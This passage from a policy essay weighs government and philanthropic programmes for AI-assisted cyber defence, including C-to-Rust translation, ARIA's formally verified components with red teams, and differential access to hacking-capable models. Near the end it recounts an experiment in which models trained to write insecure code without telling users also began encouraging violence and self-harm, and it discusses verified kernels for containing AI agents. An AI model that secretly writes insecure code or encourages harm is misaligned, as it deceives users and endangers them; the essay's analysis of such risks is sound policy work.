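The budget is about $1 a line, while Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1,000 a line for rewriting old code. The plan allows $5 million for AI, or 5 cents a line, which is plausible because the Reboot system translated its six interpreters for 6 to 11 cents a line with a 2025 model. The staffing is harder to believe, because each of the 15 Rust engineers validating the translations would have to approve about 6,000 lines every working day for five years. They would have to rely almost entirely on automatic checks, and Hassnain found that such checks had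 accepted dozens of faulty translations.

Bradley and Sastry cite DARPA's TRACTOR programme as a source of translation methods, and they see their own project as applying such methods and getting people to use the results. According to IFP, by early 2026 Bradley had won grants from it and other philanthropic funders to explore founding the non-profit. Less than four years then remained to translate all 100 million lines.

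A British project has a much smaller goal. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu version of Linux, is paying for a three-year PhD at the University of Bristol, with matching public money. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) describes the aim as translating programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. The test cases are two programs that help protect Ubuntu, and Canonical does not promise to use the translations even if the research succeeds.

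### ARIA's bet on proofs

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing whether AI can make formal verification practical for important software. Its May 2026 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for this. Each team gets roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million to build software components with machine-checked proofs, and a separate red team gets £2 to £3 million to attack them. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one for the red team to attack, and one to review the results and choose the next target.

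ARIA is now funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The first cycle was due to begin in September 2026, so it is too early to judge the projects.

ARIA cites HACMS as a demonstration that verified systems can withstand a red team, and seL4 as an example of how much labour a proof used to take. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, was the first manager of HACMS, and ARIA seems to have applied some lessons from HACMS to its new programme. It warns applicants that a specification may be incomplete, which was the problem with the HACMS geofence. It also calls adoption the ultimate test of success, and may take away a team's commercial rights if the team has made no move towards deployment within a year of finishing.

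However, ARIA's red team will have one week per cycle to attack several systems at once, while the HACMS red team had six weeks for an assessment. ARIA's red team will be able to watch the teams' work beforehand and use AI, which may make up for some of the difference in time.

Nora Ammann, who directs the programme, overstates the HACMS result. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) says that expert red teams could not break the verified flight software, but the red team's final report still listed critical communications flaws. Ammann is more careful about what came afterwards, writing that formal methods "have never quite made the jump" to being useful in practice at scale.

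### Research that favours defence, and earlier access to models

Withers, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that federal agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation pay for research that helps defenders more than attackers. He lists AI systems that are harder to deceive, ways for organisations to analyse their combined threat data without revealing it to each other, and formal verification of far more software. He gives TRACTOR as an example of work to continue, but doesn't propose a budget.

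Other proposals concern who may use the strongest AI models. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes "differential access", in which an AI developer would promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny almost everyone access to the most dangerous. Some defenders would still get access to the most dangerous abilities, so that they could prepare before attackers obtained similar ones.

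AI companies already practise differential access in different ways. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of organisations. OpenAI prefers broader access with graduated safeguards, and also lets approved security firms use its models on behalf of customers who have no direct access, as OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the differential access proposal, wants the government to help, and its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* outlines what the government could do.

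Differential access partly restricts a technology, so the programmes in the earlier sections, which tried to spread one, are not close precedents. The nearest comparison is the American export controls on highly secure computer systems in the 1980s, which made those systems harder to sell even to allies. The case for restricting an AI model that can break into computers is much stronger, because the secure systems were of little use to an attacker. But the restrictions could again leave foreign organisations without protection they need.

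### What the Great Refactor might be worth

A simple formula helps to compare such programmes. Let H be the yearly harm from the flaws in question, p the share of that harm the technology prevents, r the share of systems it reaches, and y the number of years by which the programme brings adoption forward. Then

benefit = H × p × r × y

The last term accounts for additionality. If companies would have adopted the technology two years later anyway, the programme deserves credit for only those two years.

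Bradley and Sastry estimate that translating 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. They assume that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that repairing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. Preventing one flaw therefore saves

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

They don't state how many flaws they expect the code to contain, but a saving of $2 billion requires about 74,000 memory errors, or 106,000 flaws of all kinds. That is roughly one flaw per 1,000 lines, which is close to Google's historical rate for memory errors in C and C++. However, people have already found and fixed many of the flaws in old, popular libraries.

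The assumed cost of an attack could be too low, because the calculation counts one incident per exploited flaw, but a flaw in a popular library can affect thousands of organisations. Bradley and Sastry quote an estimate that Heartbleed, a memory error found in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014, cost at least $500 million to clean up. Another flaw like that would cost a quarter of their total.

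More importantly, the $2 billion estimate leaves out adoption and timing. To include them, suppose that the losses would be spread evenly over ten years. Flaws of all kinds in this code would then cost about $286 million a year, and memory errors 70% of that, or $200 million. The table compares the original claim with two other cases:

| | Original claim | High adoption | Low adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
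| Yearly harm, H | $286 million | $286 million | $286 million |
| Share prevented, p | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of systems reached, r | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Years brought forward, y | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Benefit | $2 billion | $600 million | $40 million |

The first two rows follow from Bradley and Sastry's figures and the ten-year assumption. The values of r and y for high and low adoption are invented, because nobody knows how many users would switch or how soon they would have switched without the project.

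The original claim is correct only if every user switches immediately and nobody would otherwise have switched within ten years. The project would still repay its cost about six times over with high adoption, but it would lose about $60 million with low adoption.

The project breaks even when r × y is about 0.5, for example by reaching a quarter of systems two years early. This isn't a very demanding target, so the Great Refactor could be worth funding even though its headline figure is much too optimistic. The case is weaker if memory errors cause only 20% of the harm, their share of the exploited flaws in Hanley's sample. The benefit would then be about $170 million with high adoption and $11 million with low adoption. But Hanley's sample included programs in Java and other languages, so the true share for C libraries is probably higher.

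All these cases also assume that the non-profit translates the full 100 million lines. If it translated only a tenth of them, the benefit would probably fall by less than nine tenths, because the non-profit would start with the most important libraries.

Bradley and Sastry have at least budgeted for adoption. About $17 million, or 17% of the total, would pay for grants to maintainers and for staff who help people switch. The extra money for putting the AI Cyber Challenge's systems to use after the competition was less than 5% of the prize money.

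ARIA estimates a far larger possible benefit, with a robust solution worth at least a trillion pounds a year. It puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year and attributes 30 to 40% of that to attacks on the software itself, rather than methods such as phishing. The total cost estimate partly rests on extending an old trend, and Withers gives a much lower figure of hundreds of billions of dollars a year in damage, or probably over $1 trillion with indirect costs.

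The exact total of the harm hardly matters for a £20 million programme. If a trillion pounds a year is at stake, ARIA's programme pays for itself by preventing one fifty-thousandth of the harm for one year. Almost any security project could meet that standard on paper, so a huge estimate of H doesn't help a funder choose between projects. The share of systems a project reaches is a more useful measure, and most of the earlier programmes reached only a small share.

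### Reasons to expect similar results

Government programmes have repeatedly proved ideas that companies neglected. DARPA paid for CHERI for four years before a major chip designer joined, and it paid for HACMS when contractors had little reason to verify their software. Small open-source libraries are neglected today for a similar reason. Thousands of companies depend on them, but each would rather somebody else paid for repairs. Rust would not solve the whole problem, however. Bradley and Sastry cite the 2021 Log4j flaw as an example of what can go wrong in a library maintained by a handful of volunteers, but they acknowledge that it wasn't a memory error. Log4j was written in Java, which is already memory-safe.

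A funder can also test whether a security tool meets its goals. A proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it, and a red team either escapes from a compartment or doesn't. The funder can therefore pay a team for a few months, look at the results and decide what to do next, as ARIA plans to. A campaign to change programmers' habits would be much harder to manage in this way.

But the same feature helps AI companies. Withers points out that a computer can automatically check whether a model has found and exploited a flaw, which makes such tasks ideal for training. Companies can therefore quickly improve their models at these tasks without public money, and the improvement also helps attackers.

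The argument from labour costs is stronger. Verification used to need years of work by scarce experts, and AI is taking over much of it. In a 2025 test that ARIA cites, general-purpose models had to write a program for each of 12,504 specifications and prove that the program met it. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean (a language for mathematical proofs). Today's models are much better at writing proofs. So verification, which was too expensive for most companies after HACMS, could now spread.

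Cheap labour may not be enough to get secure technology adopted, though. CHERI required very few changes to desktop software, yet Arm and its customers did not adopt it for phones. Defence contracts would still not reward suppliers for proofs, even if AI wrote them for free.

### Private money and a moving target

When HACMS began, few companies were spending much on verified software. Funders of defensive AI are in a different position because, according to IFP, the OpenAI Foundation alone has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases. One per cent of that would exceed the combined budgets of the Great Refactor and ARIA's call.

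Private spending reduces y in the formula, because companies may soon do the same work themselves. Bradley's first grants came from philanthropists, so even the Great Refactor might not need the government. But even a large private budget may not fund all the work needed, such as repairs to small libraries with no paying customer.

The speed of AI progress is a problem for any programme with a fixed plan. ARIA's cybersecurity call is part of a £59 million programme that originally planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop specialised machine-learning systems. ARIA cancelled that part and a second round of projects on uses such as energy networks. It explains that AI had advanced faster than it projected, and that it would be more useful to build verification tools that any strong AI system could use.

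Cancelling was probably right, since the specialised systems might have been obsolete before they were finished. ARIA could change course because it had divided the money into stages, an option closed to a five-year programme that commits everything at the start. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* quotes a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate they would double 15 times in five years, which is too much change for anyone to plan for sensibly.

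A precise specification of a network protocol, or a good set of tests for an old library, however, becomes more useful as AI improves, because a stronger model can do more with it. Bradley and Sastry would spend little on specialised translation tools and expect general models to solve many of the remaining difficulties.

### Why AI models are harder to specify than arrays

Defensive AI can also mean making AI models trustworthy, but the precedents are much less useful for that. Memory safety is an exact rule that a processor or compiler can check, and it is the same for a browser and a helicopter's software. Nobody has a comparable rule for whether a model is honest or harmless.

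Even ordinary software can be difficult to specify. Ammann describes how a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This requirement is unusually clear, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. A specification for a model's behaviour would have many more such gaps. Withers recounts an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also began to encourage violence and self-harm, which nobody had trained them to do. A list of forbidden behaviour written beforehand might easily have missed this.

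ARIA originally planned to deal with such problems by having people describe a system and its surroundings mathematically and state what counted as safe. An AI system would then have to prove that its decisions met that standard. This could work for an electricity grid, where engineers can measure the loads and know the limits, but it is hard to see how it would work for a model that gives advice to millions of people.

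The HACMS experience is most relevant to containment. "This program cannot reach the network" is a clear requirement, whether the program is a camera driver or an AI agent, and a verified kernel can enforce it. Enforcing it would limit the damage a bad model could do, but would not make the model more trustworthy, and people often want AI agents to have network access.

### Tools that attackers can use too

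Ammann estimates that better bug-finding models help attackers and defenders about equally, before counting the time defenders need to install patches. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* acknowledges that attack and defence often depend on the same knowledge.

DARPA's first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, may already have helped a rival. Withers reports that it seems to have inspired government-backed projects in China to build automatic tools for finding and exploiting flaws. Dozens of these projects are reportedly under way. China might well have started them anyway, but anyone can learn from a public contest which methods work. DARPA also required the finalists in its later contest to publish their systems.

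*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could change the contest between attackers and defenders, and finds no single answer to which side gains. A funder therefore has to judge each tool separately.

A proof or a rewrite in a memory-safe language gives an attacker much less. Someone who steals the proof of a kernel learns mainly that certain attacks won't work. But an attacker could compare a new Rust library with the old C version to find errors that the translation removed, and attack the many users who still run the old one. A failed proof can also show exactly how to break a program. These risks are manageable if the project fixes known flaws in the old version before it publishes the new one, and keeps its failed proofs private.

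### Can defenders use the tools first?

Supporters of bug-finding tools can reply that defenders can search for flaws first. A software company can scan its code before anyone else sees it and remove flaws that an attacker would otherwise have found. Early access to the strongest models gives defenders the same advantage with programs already in use.

How well this works depends on whether stronger AI systems find everything that weaker ones do, a question Withers raises. If they do, a defender who scans with the best model leaves no flaws for an attacker with a worse one to find. The AI Cyber Challenge gives some evidence that they don't, because an ordinary fuzzer found two planted flaws that all seven finalists had missed. The fuzzer had an easier task, though, and current models are much stronger than those in the contest. Still, a defender probably needs several different tools to be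 reasonably safe.

The head start is also short. IAPS cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and notes that OpenAI released a model with nearly the same hacking ability as Mythos within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. At the recent rate of repairs in Anthropic's public record, about 150 of the thousands of flaws Anthropic had reported would be fixed during a seven-month lead. Even several times as many repairs would leave most of the flaws open.

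The main weakness of early access is that some defenders, such as small hospitals, may have nobody who can act on what a powerful model finds. CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that the benefit depends on defenders quickly picking out and repairing the most urgent flaws. In Lawfare, some of the people who coined the term "differential access" criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for having no concrete strategy to help the organisations that most need protection.

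Slow organisations used to have some protection because attacks took skilled work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites 2017 research finding that experts needed about three weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. AI can reduce the time and skill needed. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agency heads of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged company boards to respond within months instead of years, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

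Installing every repair immediately is risky too. Withers cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread disruption in July 2024. A power company may reasonably prefer to test an update for a few weeks before installing it at a substation.

Safe rewrites face this delay too, because a Rust library protects nobody until people install it, and Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software. But one replacement can remove thousands of possible memory errors, while a patch usually removes a single flaw. An organisation that can manage only one update every few years would therefore gain much more from the rewrite.

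Some old equipment will never get either. For such systems, ARIA is interested in verified components that engineers can add at the edge of a network without changing the equipment behind them. The mission computer on the rebuilt HACMS helicopter protected the flight computer in the same way.
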